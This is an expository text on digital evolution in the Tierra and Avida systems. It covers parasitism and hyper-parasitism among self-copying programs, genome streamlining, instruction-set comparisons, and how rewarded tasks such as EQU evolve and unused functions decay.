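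Parasites of size 51 occasionally invaded populations of size-79 programs. Ray tested one of these parasites, 51aao, against 79aab, and the two settled into a stable cycle, just as 45aaa and the ancestor had. He also tested the fourteen size-51 genotypes that had appeared earlier, and none could invade, so having 51 instructions was not enough to overcome the resistance.

51aao descended from 45aaa in one step, when seven instructions of unknown origin replaced instruction 39. A single flipped bit could not do this, but parasites in Tierra copy inexactly and move pieces of code between programs. Once a community was complex enough, this produced enough variation for evolution to continue without flipped bits or faulty instructions. Ray had not worked out the mechanism, but he suspected that parasites, which can match markers in any code within range, did not distinguish living programs from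 dead or half-built ones.

### How programs captured other programs' processors

Hosts also evolved a way to benefit from parasites. Ray's example, 80gai, differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions, and he traces this ability to two changes. Its copy routine jumps into 80gai's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the program that called it. 80gai also measures itself again after every reproduction, whereas the ancestor measures itself only once.

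When a parasite calls this copy routine, its processor first copies the parasite, because its registers still hold the parasite's address and length. The processor then continues into 80gai's reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite's code. There it runs the instructions that measure 80gai, which replace the parasite's address and length in the registers with 80gai's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of 80gai. The ancestor takes 26 steps to measure itself, so if 80gai takes a similar number, measuring itself before every copy adds only about 3% to the work of reproduction.

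A program like 80gai is a hyper-parasite, although it can also reproduce alone, unlike most parasites of parasites in nature. In Tierra, a parasite uses another program's code, while a hyper-parasite uses another program's processor time. Capturing a processor does not break the rule against writing to other programs' memory, because the parasite's processor itself requests each new block that it fills with the hyper-parasite's genome.

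Ray (1996), in *hyper-parasites*, points out that parasites are vulnerable because they run foreign code. A hyper-parasite can use a parasite's captured processor as well as its own to build two offspring at once, and parasites may disappear quickly. In the history Ray describes, hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs.

### Social replicators and cheaters

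Shorter programs then evolved that could reproduce only in groups. In 61acg, which has 61 instructions, the jump back to the measuring code searches for a marker at the end of a genome, not at the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the search finds the marker at the end of that neighbour. The processor then runs off the end of the neighbour into the beginning of 61acg and carries on as normal. Without such a neighbour, 61acg cannot reproduce. Ray calls such programs "social" because each one receives its neighbour's jump and passes it on.

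Ray says this could evolve because the population was genetically uniform. The code of 61acg supports this explanation, since the program needs a neighbour with the right ending and would rarely find one in a mixed population. The benefit seems to have been a shorter genome. The ancestor uses six four-symbol markers and their reverses, which take up twelve of the sixteen possible patterns. The social programs shortened their markers to three symbols, which allow only eight patterns, enough for four markers and their reverses. Using a neighbour's ending helped them manage with fewer markers.

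Even shorter programs then took advantage of the jumps between neighbours. A 27-instruction program such as 27aab lies between two social programs. When a processor runs off the end of the upper program, it enters 27aab and loads the address and length of 27aab into its registers. It then enters the lower program past the code that would have measured the lower program, so it copies 27aab instead. Ray calls these programs cheaters, or hyper-hyper-parasites. Each advantage depended on something other replicators had recently evolved, so these stages would have been hard to predict from the ancestor and the rules of Tierra alone.

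Ray's account of how these programs work is well supported, because anyone with their listings can trace what each instruction does. How often the same series of stages would occur is much less certain. Ray describes parasites as a typical outcome and mentions more than one population that size-79 programs dominated. For the later stages, he gives one example each of a hyper-parasite, a social program and a cheater, but doesn't say how many runs produced each kind. The whole arms race took about a billion executed instructions, apparently in a single run. Another run might have skipped a stage or evolved differently.

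### Why host and parasite numbers rise and fall

To study how these programs affected each other's numbers, Ray turned mutation off and allowed only exact copies to survive. In a mixed population of ancestors and 45aaa parasites, the parasites multiply while hosts are plentiful. As hosts become scarce, more of the parasites' calls find no copy routine. Each failed call counts as an error and moves the parasite towards the top of the reaper's queue. The parasites die off, the hosts recover and the cycle repeats.

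The search limit gives a rough idea of when parasites start to fail. A search of 200 to 400 instructions in each direction covers 400 to 800 of the memory's 60,000 instructions. If hosts are spread evenly through memory, a parasite has on average less than one host within reach when fewer than about 75 to 150 hosts remain. Parasites might last a little longer than this because the code of dead hosts stays in memory.

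Ray compares these cycles to the model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised for predators and prey. For H hosts and P parasites it reads

dH/dt = aH − bHP

dP/dt = cHP − dP

Here a is the hosts' growth rate without parasites, b measures the harm that parasites do, c measures how well parasites reproduce when they meet hosts, and d is the rate at which parasites die without hosts. The second equation describes Tierra's parasites well because they need a host nearby to reproduce. The first fits less well because Tierra's parasites harm hosts less directly than predators harm prey. They occupy memory, which the reaper then frees by killing older programs, including hosts. The model also lets hosts multiply without limit, while Tierra's memory is usually full. The model explains why the numbers should cycle, but it would need changes to predict the size or timing of the cycles.

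### Parasites and the number of surviving hosts

Ray also tested how long non-parasitic programs of different lengths could coexist, and found that small differences in length mattered little over the periods he tested. A program of 79 instructions settled into a stable cycle when paired with one of 80 or 81. With one of 82, the cycle became chaotic after about 4 million instructions, but neither program gained an advantage. The shorter program gained a clear advantage only against one of size 90, and a program of size 93 died out after about 6 million instructions. One program of size 89, however, disappeared in less than a million because it needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself.

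In another experiment, Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. He then started the same community again with the parasite 45aaa added. This time 15 host sizes survived, along with the parasite.

Ray suggests that 45aaa acted as a "keystone" species. In ecology, a keystone predator preserves variety by keeping down the strongest competitor, which would otherwise crowd out the rest. But a parasite in Tierra does its host no direct harm, so it is not obvious why the strongest hosts should suffer most. Parasites may instead have delayed extinctions, so that some of the extra sizes were still dying out when the experiment stopped. Ray measured time by the number of instructions the whole system executed, including those of the parasites. Thirty million instructions allow about 100 generations in a memory full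 of ancestors, but fewer host generations if parasites use much of the processor time. Comparing the communities after equal numbers of host generations would help to settle this, and so would repeating the experiment, since Ray reports only one run with the parasite and one without.

### The design choices that made parasitism possible

Ray emphasises that he did not program these interactions into Tierra, but his design made them possible. He wrote that the operating system and the instruction set together determine which interactions can occur. The most important choice was to let programs run each other's code. If the virtual machine had confined each processor to its own program's memory, the mutant with the altered instruction 42 could not have reached the copy routine it called and would have left no descendants.

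The markers were almost as important. Lehman and colleagues say that all of Tierra's parasites, hyper-parasites, social programs and cheaters relied on them. A jump to a numbered address would reach a neighbour's copy routine only if the routine happened to be at that address, whereas a search for a marker finds the routine anywhere within range. *Tierra's missing neutrality* explains that two programs interact when the nearest match for one program's marker lies in the other's code, and that most interactions involve only two programs.

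Ray added write protection to keep programs intact, but it also helped parasites. A parasite needs hosts whose copy routines keep working, and in Core World other programs would soon have overwritten those routines. The ancestor's design also made parasitism easier. Its copy routine uses whatever address and length are in the registers, and its markers for the copy routine and the end of the program differ by one symbol. If they had differed by two, 45aaa could not have arisen from a single flipped bit, though other mutations might still have produced a parasite.

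Ray showed how easily programs can share code by cutting the ancestor into two overlapping programs, of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership in which each reproduced by using code from the other. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved on their own.

Tierra succeeded on the first attempt, so Ray could not tell which of its features were essential for evolution. Markers and shared code are not essential for parasitism in general, because Barricelli's parasitic groups had no code to run and reproduced just by being next to numbers they needed.

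## Tierra: smaller and faster copiers

The parasite 45aaa has a short genome because it uses its host's copy routine, but programs that copied themselves without help also became much shorter. This is streamlining, the loss of code or functions that do not improve the speed or reliability of copying enough to offset the burden of keeping them. Whether it happened depended on how Tierra divided processor time among programs, and under some rules genomes grew to hundreds or even thousands of instructions.

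### From 80 instructions to 22

Tierra's ancestor takes 839 processor cycles to make its first copy, where a cycle is one executed instruction. Ray (1995), in *Evolutionary Optimization*, describes a descendant of 22 instructions that takes 146. It has less to copy, and it spends fewer cycles on each instruction:

839 / 146 ≈ (80 / 22) × (10.5 / 6.6) ≈ 3.6 × 1.6

If the descendant still took 10.5 cycles per instruction, it would need 231 cycles to copy itself. By this calculation, its shorter length accounts for 608 of the 693 cycles saved, and using fewer cycles per instruction accounts for the other 85.

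Much of the ancestor was easy to shorten because 48 of its 80 instructions are marker symbols, arranged in twelve groups of four. Removing all of them would still leave 32 instructions, so the 22-instruction program must also have lost working instructions. In one run, Ray found programs that had lost the marker at their end. They located the marker at their beginning and another in the middle, subtracted one position from the other to get half their length, and doubled it.

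The markers also slowed down copying. Each pass through the ancestor's copy loop takes ten cycles. Four copy the instruction and update the registers, one tests whether any instructions are left to copy, and one jumps back to the start. On every pass but the last, the processor skips the loop's exit jump and spends the other four cycles stepping through the marker symbols that follow it, which do nothing. Without them, the loop would take six cycles, as it does in the 22-instruction program. Thearling and Ray (1994), in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, likewise attribute gradual improvement in their runs to shorter markers and to programs using the side effects of some instructions.

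Genomes shrank fastest when the mutation rate was just below the level that endangered the population. Ray tried eight rates, from one at which mutation hit every program in each generation to one at which it hit one in 128. Communities often died out when mutation hit all or half of the programs. At one in four, communities survived and their genomes shrank fastest, and shrinkage was slower at each lower rate. The greatest variety of program sizes coexisted at one in eight or one in sixteen, and many of those sizes belonged to parasites.

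Ray repeated the one-in-four run, changing only the seed of the random number generator. In each run, the programs shrank to a certain length and got no shorter, however long the run continued. That length was 22 instructions in one run, and 27 and 30 in others. He concluded that evolution could get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves even though a very different program would be better.

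### Unrolling the copy loop

The test and the jump back are overhead because they copy nothing. A loop that copies three instructions per pass needs only a third as many tests and jumps. Programmers call this technique "unrolling the loop". Ray (1995), in *an intricate adaptation*, found it in a program from the end of a run that executed fifteen billion instructions.

This program's genome has 36 instructions, less than half the ancestor's length, but its copy loop is more intricate. Each pass through the loop takes 18 cycles and copies three instructions, or six cycles per instruction. The program also has a way of getting extra processor time. It measures itself, doubles the result and requests a block of 72 cells for an offspring of 36 instructions. In that run, the slicer set the length of a program's turn by the size of its block, so the program received twice the time it would have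 had with a 36-cell block. Its count of instructions left to copy also starts at 72, so the loop has to subtract two for every instruction it copies. This adds three cycles to each pass, without which copying would take five cycles per instruction. Allowing for the doubled time, each instruction takes the equivalent of three cycles, compared with the ancestor's ten.

The rule was meant to make selection neutral towards size, but it did so only for programs that filled the memory they requested, which Ray had not required. In a later version of Tierra, a program could release an offspring only after writing to at least 30% of its block, which would limit the gain to about threefold.

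Ray (1995) wonders in *Increasing Complexity* how random bit flips could have produced the unrolled loop, since it works only when every part is in place. The order of the steps differs among the three repeats, so the loop did not arise simply by duplicating a finished block of code. Other runs produced loops that copy two instructions per pass, which suggests that unrolling can happen in stages.

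The computer scientist Lance Williams argues that self-copying programs have evolved only "degenerate" methods of replication. The unrolled loop is a counterexample, but perhaps an unusual one. Ray (2000), in *Evolution of Complexity*, accepts that individual replicators in the original Tierra generally did not become more complex, and that evolution there always stopped permanently.

### Four instruction sets

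The length at which genomes stopped shrinking depended on the machine language. In 1992, a group met at the Santa Fe Institute to improve Tierra's instruction set (Ray 1995, *Four Artificial Worlds*). They could not agree, so Ray built all three alternatives they had suggested. The new sets differed from one another mainly in how a program moves numbers between registers. Set 2 referred to registers indirectly, through a layer of "shadow" registers. Set 3 worked like a Hewlett-Packard calculator, and set 4 moved every number through a stack. Ray adapted the ancestor to each language and carried out 28 runs, reported in *Evolutionary Patterns in Four Different Worlds* (1995).

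| Instruction set | Runs | Ancestor's length | Smallest program in each run | Average, as share of ancestor | Generations until shrinking stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 4 | 73 | 22–27 | 35% | usually under 600 |
| 2 | 8 | 94 | 54–60 | 60% | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 93 | 34–54 | 48% | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 82 | 23–43 | 34% | about 350–2,000 |

The best result with set 2 was a longer genome than the worst with set 4, so chance differences between runs cannot explain the gap. Ray did not establish which features of the languages were responsible. Genomes shrank gradually with sets 2 and 3, and mostly gradually with set 1, but with set 4 their length stayed constant for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Ray found that the sequences changed a great deal during these periods of constant length, much as Sayama's loops continued to evolve after reaching their minimum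 size.

In *Complex Structures* (1995), Ray questions whether the larger endpoints with set 4 were inferior. These programs had unrolled their loops and used fewer cycles per instruction copied than the smaller ones. The table gives his figures for six of the eight endpoints, along with the total cycles per copy (length multiplied by cycles per instruction copied).

| Length | Instructions copied per pass | Cycles per instruction | Cycles per copy |
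|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |
| 35 | 3 | 3.49 | 122 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 24 | 2 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 26 | 1 | 5.19 | 135 |

These runs favoured small programs. If all programs get equal turns, the one that uses the fewest cycles per copy reproduces most often, regardless of how many cycles it uses per instruction. The 24-instruction program is therefore the best of the endpoints, and the 43-instruction program takes 50% longer to reproduce. The longer program persisted because it evolved in a separate run and never competed with the shorter one, so Ray's first explanation, that some runs got stuck at local optima, still holds. If turns were proportional to length, however, reproduction rate would depend on cycles per instruction, and the 43-instruction program would reproduce 19% more often than the 24-instruction one.

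### When longer genomes win

The slicer gives each program turns in proportion to L^p, where L is the program's length and p is what Ray called the "slicer power". Selection favours short genomes when p is below 1 and long ones when it is above 1. With p = 1.5, for example, a program twice as long as another reproduces 41% more often if both spend the same number of cycles on each instruction. Spending fewer cycles per instruction helps a program whatever the value of p.

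Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, used p = 1. Genomes stayed at 80-odd instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million executed instructions, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Ancestors filling the memory execute about 300,000 instructions per generation, so the change took about three to seven generations. None of these communities returned to short genomes.

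Ray does not explain the jump. With p = 1, a program no longer loses turns by being longer. He had also let searches for markers extend 10,000 instructions, enough to connect distant parts of a long program. But copying errors still put long genomes at a disadvantage. At one error per 1,000 instructions, 92% of copies of an 80-instruction genome are perfect, compared with 55% for a genome of 600. To take over, the longer programs needed either to reproduce about 70% more often or to have a lot of code in which errors did no harm. They could have gained such an advantage by requesting more memory than their genomes filled, as the 36-instruction program did. The speed of the change suggests a fault in self-measurement. A program that missed its own end marker and found a matching one further on would also copy everything in between.

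When Ray set the slicer to favour large programs, genomes usually grew steadily until they levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they passed 23,000 with no sign of levelling off. A single program of that length and its unfinished offspring would fill more than three quarters of a memory of the usual size. Even at one error per 2,500 instructions, the low end of Ray's usual range, only about one copy in 10,000 would be perfect. Unless Ray used a lower error rate, most of that genome must have tolerated errors.

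Longer genomes can also outcompete shorter ones by copying faster. Thearling and Ray let a program run several processors on the same genome and gave each processor its own full turn. Their ancestor had 82 instructions and two processors, each of which copied half the genome. Its descendants shrank to 44 instructions. After about 215 million cycles, programs with four processors and 52 instructions replaced them because the longer programs reproduced in about 30% less time.

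Fifteen of those 52 instructions played no part in the program's algorithm, but they made its length divisible by four, so the processors could share the copying equally. By one billion cycles, the genome had shrunk to 48, then 44, then 40 instructions, while the algorithm stayed the same. Three idle instructions remained, and losing any one of them would have left the copying unequally divided.

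In an earlier experiment, no program evolved to use more processors than its ancestor's two. Tierra's language then had an instruction to create a processor, but it made dividing the copying among several processors awkward. Programs with more than two processors evolved only after Thearling and Ray added four instructions for dividing the copying.

### Communities that died after their genomes grew

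Two of Ray's communities died out after long runs, shortly after the dominant genome length rose from around 400 to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. In one, only a few programs could still reproduce by the end, and their offspring were sterile. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate while genomes grew roughly tenfold, and he suggests that few programs of such lengths could copy themselves accurately.

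The fidelity formula, F = (1 − u)^L, supports this at the upper end of Ray's usual range of error rates:

| Genome length L | Perfect copies at u = 0.001 | Perfect copies at u = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92% | 97% |
| 400 | 67% | 85% |
| 700 | 50% | 76% |
| 1,400 | 25% | 57% |

At a copying error rate of u = 0.001 per instruction, about half the copies of a 700-instruction genome contain errors, as do about three quarters of the copies of a 1,400-instruction genome. Communities of short programs became unstable in the same range, when mutation hit between half and all of the programs in each generation. Background mutation would also flip about 0.7 bits in a 1,400-instruction parent during each reproduction, if the parent copied at the ancestor's speed.

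Low fidelity may not have been the only cause. Other communities of long programs recovered from chaotic periods in which no program produced offspring of even its own length. Long genomes also keep the population small. The memory that holds 375 ancestors has room for only about 20 programs of 1,400 instructions, so a few unlucky failures could end the community.

### Network Tierra: sensing and migration

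The original ancestor could only replicate, so streamlining had no other ability to remove. In 1996, Ray began running Tierra on a network of ordinary computers, with an ancestor that could also examine other machines and send its offspring to them. Network Tierra used only idle processor time and went to sleep when someone touched the keyboard or mouse. Ray (1998) reports that 37% of readings taken across 148 machines over two days showed a sleeping machine. Programs sent to a sleeping machine died, so the ability to choose a good destination looked valuable.

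*The Network Ancestor* (Ray, 1998) describes how the new ancestor chose a machine for its offspring. The ancestor's genome was 320 bytes long, with one instruction per byte. Two processors copied the genome while eight others gathered data on fifteen machines and compared them. The offspring went to the machine with the most processor speed per resident program.

In early tests, the network lost more than 90% of migrating programs on the way, and programs soon evolved to reproduce only on their own machine. Ray's team repaired the connections and added an "apocalypse", which periodically killed every program on a machine. A lineage that stayed on one machine would now die out, and in later runs programs continued to migrate.

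However, the programs stopped choosing where to go. At first they stepped through the list of machines instead of comparing them, and later they lost the sensing code altogether. In one test, Ray limited each program to sixteen processors. The number of processors used for copying was normally a power of two, so a program that kept even one for sensing could use only eight for copying. Without sensing, it could use all sixteen.

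In *Non-functional Sensory System*, Ray (1998) describes a typical program that had lost its sensing code. Its genome had grown to 4,352 bytes, more than thirteen times the ancestor's length, but it executed only 125 of them. By then a program could use up to 256 processors, and this one used them all for copying, with each processor copying 17 bytes. It finished a copy after 202 parallel cycles, while the ancestor needed about 1,030. It then moved to a machine chosen at random. A lineage can therefore lose a function while its genome grows, if it has enough processors to copy the longer genome quickly.

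In October 1997, Ray's team discovered that the sensing system had never worked properly. One fault gave every program data on the same few machines and none on about 90% of the network. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that after the repairs, programs kept their sensing code indefinitely. They used between 4 and 32 processors each for copying and for sensing, far fewer than the limit. Several times, a gene was duplicated, and the sensing processors' version gradually diverged from the copying processors' version. Ray later found that the sensing processors had divided into two groups with different tasks.

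This unplanned comparison is good evidence that selection kept the sensing code because it had become useful, even though the team fixed several faults at once. The repairs changed the data that programs received but not the processors needed to gather it. The programs had lost sensing when it used up processors without helping them find where their offspring would do well.

### Spiegelman's RNA

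Molecules can lose functions in the same way. In 1967, Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Sol Spiegelman described an experiment with the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put the RNA in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They shortened the time between transfers, which favoured molecules that could be copied quickly. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length and could no longer infect bacteria. The shrinkage in Tierra, from 80 instructions to 22, was similar at 73%. But the 22-instruction program still had to contain its own copying code. The RNA could lose its genes for the enzyme, which the experimenters supplied, and for the virus's coat, which copying did not require. This made it more like one of Tierra's parasites, which could drop the copy routine as long as a host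 provided one.

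## Avida: which functions survive

Ray's team learned by accident that programs in Network Tierra kept their sensing code only when it was useful. In Avida, an experimenter can set how large a reward programs get for performing a function, then remove the reward and see what happens to the function.

### Separate machines on a grid

Each Avida program has its own memory and virtual processor. It cannot run a neighbour's code, so parasites like Tierra's appear only in experiments that let one program enter another. The programs live on a grid, usually of 3,600 cells, with one program per cell. When a program divides, its offspring goes into the parent's own cell or one of the eight around it, chosen at random, and replaces the program there. Tierra's reaper tended not to remove programs that made few errors, but in Avida the offspring replaces a program regardless of its quality. A lineage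 survives when its programs divide before their neighbours' offspring replace them.

A genome is a circular sequence of instructions of 26 kinds. Besides copying itself, a program can read 32-bit numbers, process them and output a result. Avida compares the output with the correct answers for a set of logic functions and rewards a match, however the program arrived at it. Only one instruction, nand, performs logic. It returns 0 at each bit position where both inputs have a 1, and 1 at every other position. Programs have to build every other function from nand and instructions that move and store numbers.

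### When a task pays

A program's merit sets its share of the processor time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, made merit equal to the length of the genome multiplied by the rewards for all the tasks the program performs. How often a program reproduces then depends on

merit / cycles needed to make one offspring

Including length in merit gives long genomes extra time for their extra copying, much as a slicer power of 1 did in Tierra.

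Their ancestor has 50 instructions and needs 189 cycles to produce each offspring. Suppose a descendant gains ten instructions that compute NAND, a task that doubles merit, and the longer genome and the task together raise the cycles needed per offspring to 240.

| Program | Merit | Cycles per offspring | Merit / cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 50 | 189 | 0.265 |
| Descendant with NAND | 60 × 2 = 120 | 240 | 0.500 |
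| Descendant, if NAND paid only 5% | 60 × 1.05 = 63 | 240 | 0.263 |

The descendant needs 27% more cycles but reproduces 1.9 times as often. If length earned no processor time, it would still reproduce about 1.6 times as often. But with a reward of only 5%, the same ten instructions would be a slight disadvantage.

### Evolving the hardest task

Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine tasks. The reward doubled with each additional nand that a task requires.

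| Tasks | Fewest nands | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU ("equals") gives a 1 wherever two numbers have the same bit and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The shortest program for EQU that the experimenters could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself. A program could receive each reward only once in its life. The rewards multiplied, so a program that performed all nine tasks received about 34 million (2^25) times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none.

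Each population began as 3,600 copies of the 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of being replaced with a random one, and insertions and deletions brought the average to 0.225 mutations per offspring. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. No single mutation could make the ancestor perform even the simplest task.

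EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough, but the lineages that evolved it took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. By the end of that run, the most common program had 83 instructions and performed all nine tasks.

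To find out which instructions EQU depended on, the researchers took the first program in that population to perform it and replaced its 60 instructions one at a time with a blank. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions and three were essential for copying. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, and all but one of those had evolved for other purposes before any program in the lineage could perform EQU.

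EQU lasted to the end of the run, even though many single changes could destroy it, because selection removed the mutants that lost it and its 32-fold reward. Across the 23 populations, the first programs to perform EQU depended on 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. These counts are minimums, because replacing one instruction at a time doesn't detect code that is backed up elsewhere in the program. The program with the count of 17 had such redundant code.

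### Why the simpler tasks had to pay

Lenski and colleagues then withdrew the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler tasks, in all 36 possible ways, and ran ten populations under each scheme. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, so no particular simpler task was essential. It evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every task was rewarded, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

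When the experiment rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. Their genomes were smaller and their generations shorter, so each population produced about 21 million different genotypes on average, compared with 12 million when every task was rewarded. But selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which EQU could have evolved.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate stages. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such stages. This is a good answer if the question is whether complex functions can evolve step by step. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often a function that someone wants will have simpler versions that are also rewarded, because the experimenters chose tasks that build on one another and rewarded each one generously.

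Programs can lose a rewarded task when they gain one with a larger reward. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler task and 13 made copying less efficient. Twenty of the 23 would have been harmful overall if EQU had not been rewarded. In the closely traced population, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed AND, and the one before it had destroyed NAND. Both tasks were still rewarded, so selection favored regaining them, and from step 306 onwards the lineage performed all nine tasks.

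### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

The mutation that destroyed NAND at step 110 cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried it, yet one of them produced the offspring that performed EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in that offspring, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on the mutation. They found the same dependence in three of the 23 populations. Most of the other harmful mutations that preceded EQU in the closely traced population reduced fitness by less than 3%.

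Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, find it less surprising than it seems that a harmful mutation can be a step towards a new function. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s persists for about 1/s generations, during which a second mutation can rescue it. If the two mutations occur at rates μ₁ and μ₂, successful pairs arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s per program. In this experiment, a given replacement at a given position occurs about once in 10,000 copies. With s = 0.5, any given pair should therefore arise about once per run in a population of 3,600. Barton and Zuidema note that such pairs would rarely succeed in most living organisms because their mutation rates are much lower. In Avida, though, a lineage can reach some functions even when every direct route passes through a worse program.

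### When tasks stop paying

In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) first evolved ten "generalists" in a world that rewarded all nine functions. Each generalist performed between six and nine of them, always including EQU. Each then founded ten populations in a world that rewarded only EQU, but rewarded it every time a program performed it. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski published a version of the study in 2007.

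Fitness rose in all 100 populations. In most of them, organisms came to perform EQU tens or hundreds of times per life, whereas their ancestors had performed it once. Functions that no longer earned a reward often disappeared, but only seven populations lost all of them.

Ostrowski wanted to separate two possible causes of a function's loss. In mutation accumulation, the function is no longer rewarded, so mutations that break it do no harm and selection no longer removes them. In antagonistic pleiotropy, selection favors mutations that break the function, because losing it may save time or the same mutation may improve EQU.

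Avida keeps complete ancestries, so Ostrowski could trace each winning lineage to the mutation that removed a function for good and measure its effect on fitness when only EQU paid. A beneficial mutation counted as active selection, and a neutral or harmful one as neglect. Ostrowski's counts for the ten ancestors add up as follows:

| Mutations in the winning lineages | Beneficial | Neutral or harmful | Share beneficial |
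|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an unused function | 167 | 303 | 36% |
| Did not | 3,274 | 10,444 | 24% |

Neglect therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the mutations that removed functions. But mutations that removed functions were beneficial more often than other mutations in the same lineages, which suggests that selection also acted against some unused functions. This was true for eight of the ten ancestors, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. The share of function-removing mutations that were beneficial ranged from 20% for one ancestor to 71% for another. Ostrowski did not separate the mutations that saved time from those that improved EQU.

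Researchers also disagree about how much each cause contributes in bacteria. Ostrowski describes an earlier experiment in which populations of *E. coli* lived on glucose for 20,000 generations. Separate populations lost the ability to use many of the same foods other than glucose, which suggested that selection favored the losses. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, concluded instead that neutral mutations caused most of the losses during long-term evolution in this species.

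### How fast unused functions disappear

Ostrowski repeated the experiment at a higher and a lower mutation rate, and adjusted the length of the runs so that lineages accumulated about the same number of mutations. Avida's unit of time is the "update", during which the average program executes 30 instructions.

| Mutations per genome per copy | Length of run (updates) | Beneficial losses per population | Neutral or harmful losses per population | Total |
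|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1.92 | 2.76 | 4.68 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.67 | 3.03 | 4.70 |
| 0.3 | 33,000 | 1.38 | 3.20 | 4.58 |

A "loss" here is a mutation that permanently removed one or more functions. The total number of losses hardly changed, although the longest runs lasted thirty times as long as the shortest. The number of mutations in a lineage therefore determined how much it lost, and more accurate copying only delayed the decay. At the middle mutation rate, about one in thirty mutations in a winning lineage removed an unused function.

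Active selection caused a larger share of the losses when mutations were rare. Ostrowski suggests that when mutations are common, beneficial ones more often arise in competing lineages, where they prevent one another from taking over, or in programs that also carry harmful mutations.

### Why genomes grow or shrink

Copying errors alone can put pressure on genomes to shrink, even where no rule favours short programs.

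Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms*, isolated this pressure by evolving a 20-instruction program at six copying error rates, from 0.25% to 10% per instruction, with 100 populations at each rate. Genomes grew longest and gained the most tasks where errors were rare. They also swapped the highest and lowest rates halfway through some runs. Long genomes then shrank under the high rate and short ones grew under the low rate, so the difference came from the error rate and not from chance events early in each run.

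New tasks tended to appear after the genome had grown. At the lowest error rate, 87% of new tasks had an insertion within the preceding 20 ancestors, while 60% had a deletion. Insertions were only slightly more common than deletions in these lineages, so the gap is hard to explain by frequency alone. Insertions in this experiment duplicated a stretch of the existing genome, which apparently gave later mutations code to turn into a task. But many insertions were themselves beneficial, so selection could favor growth before a new task appeared.

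Under high error rates, programs packed several functions into the same instructions. This left fewer places for an error to hit but made each hit more damaging. In *Evolution of Differentiated Expression Patterns in Digital Organisms*, Ofria, Adami and colleagues found similar compression when programs ran two processors on one genome. The evolved genomes were 40% shorter than those with a single processor, but they adapted more slowly. When one instruction serves two functions, a change that improves one function can easily damage the other.

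Genomes can also grow because selection is weak. In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) started from a 15-instruction program and varied the population size. A shorter genome took less time to copy, yet the average genome grew at every population size. It reached a median of 35 instructions in populations of ten and 36 in populations of 10,000, but was shorter in populations of intermediate size. In small populations, genomes grew largely through slightly harmful insertions that spread by genetic drift. In large populations, there were enough mutations for rare beneficial insertions to occur.

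The smallest populations, with ten programs each, also gained the most tasks, a median of four compared with one for populations of 1,000 and 10,000. This comparison excludes the 47 of 100 smallest populations that died out, typically after their genomes had grown and accumulated harmful mutations. The advantage depended on insertions being as common as deletions. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, the smallest populations no longer gained more tasks than the others, and only one of them died out.

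### Which functions last

A function lasts if programs that lose it leave so many fewer offspring that selection removes them. The copying code always meets this condition in Avida, because a program that loses it cannot use a neighbour's copy routine and so leaves no descendants. Other functions meet it only while they earn the program enough extra processor time or otherwise help it reproduce.

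A small reward may not be enough for a function to evolve or survive. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) reduced the rewards until a task raised fitness by about 7.5% or less. No new tasks evolved, and programs lost the ones they already had. When the benefit was about 20%, half the tasks evolved. The error threshold helps to explain this, because it limits the amount of code that selection can protect to ln(s)/u instructions. At the copying error rate that Lenski and colleagues used, a 7.5% advantage can protect about 29 instructions, barely more than the median EQU program depended on. A 32-fold advantage could protect almost 1,400. EQU's survival in the 2003 experiment therefore depended heavily on the size of its reward.

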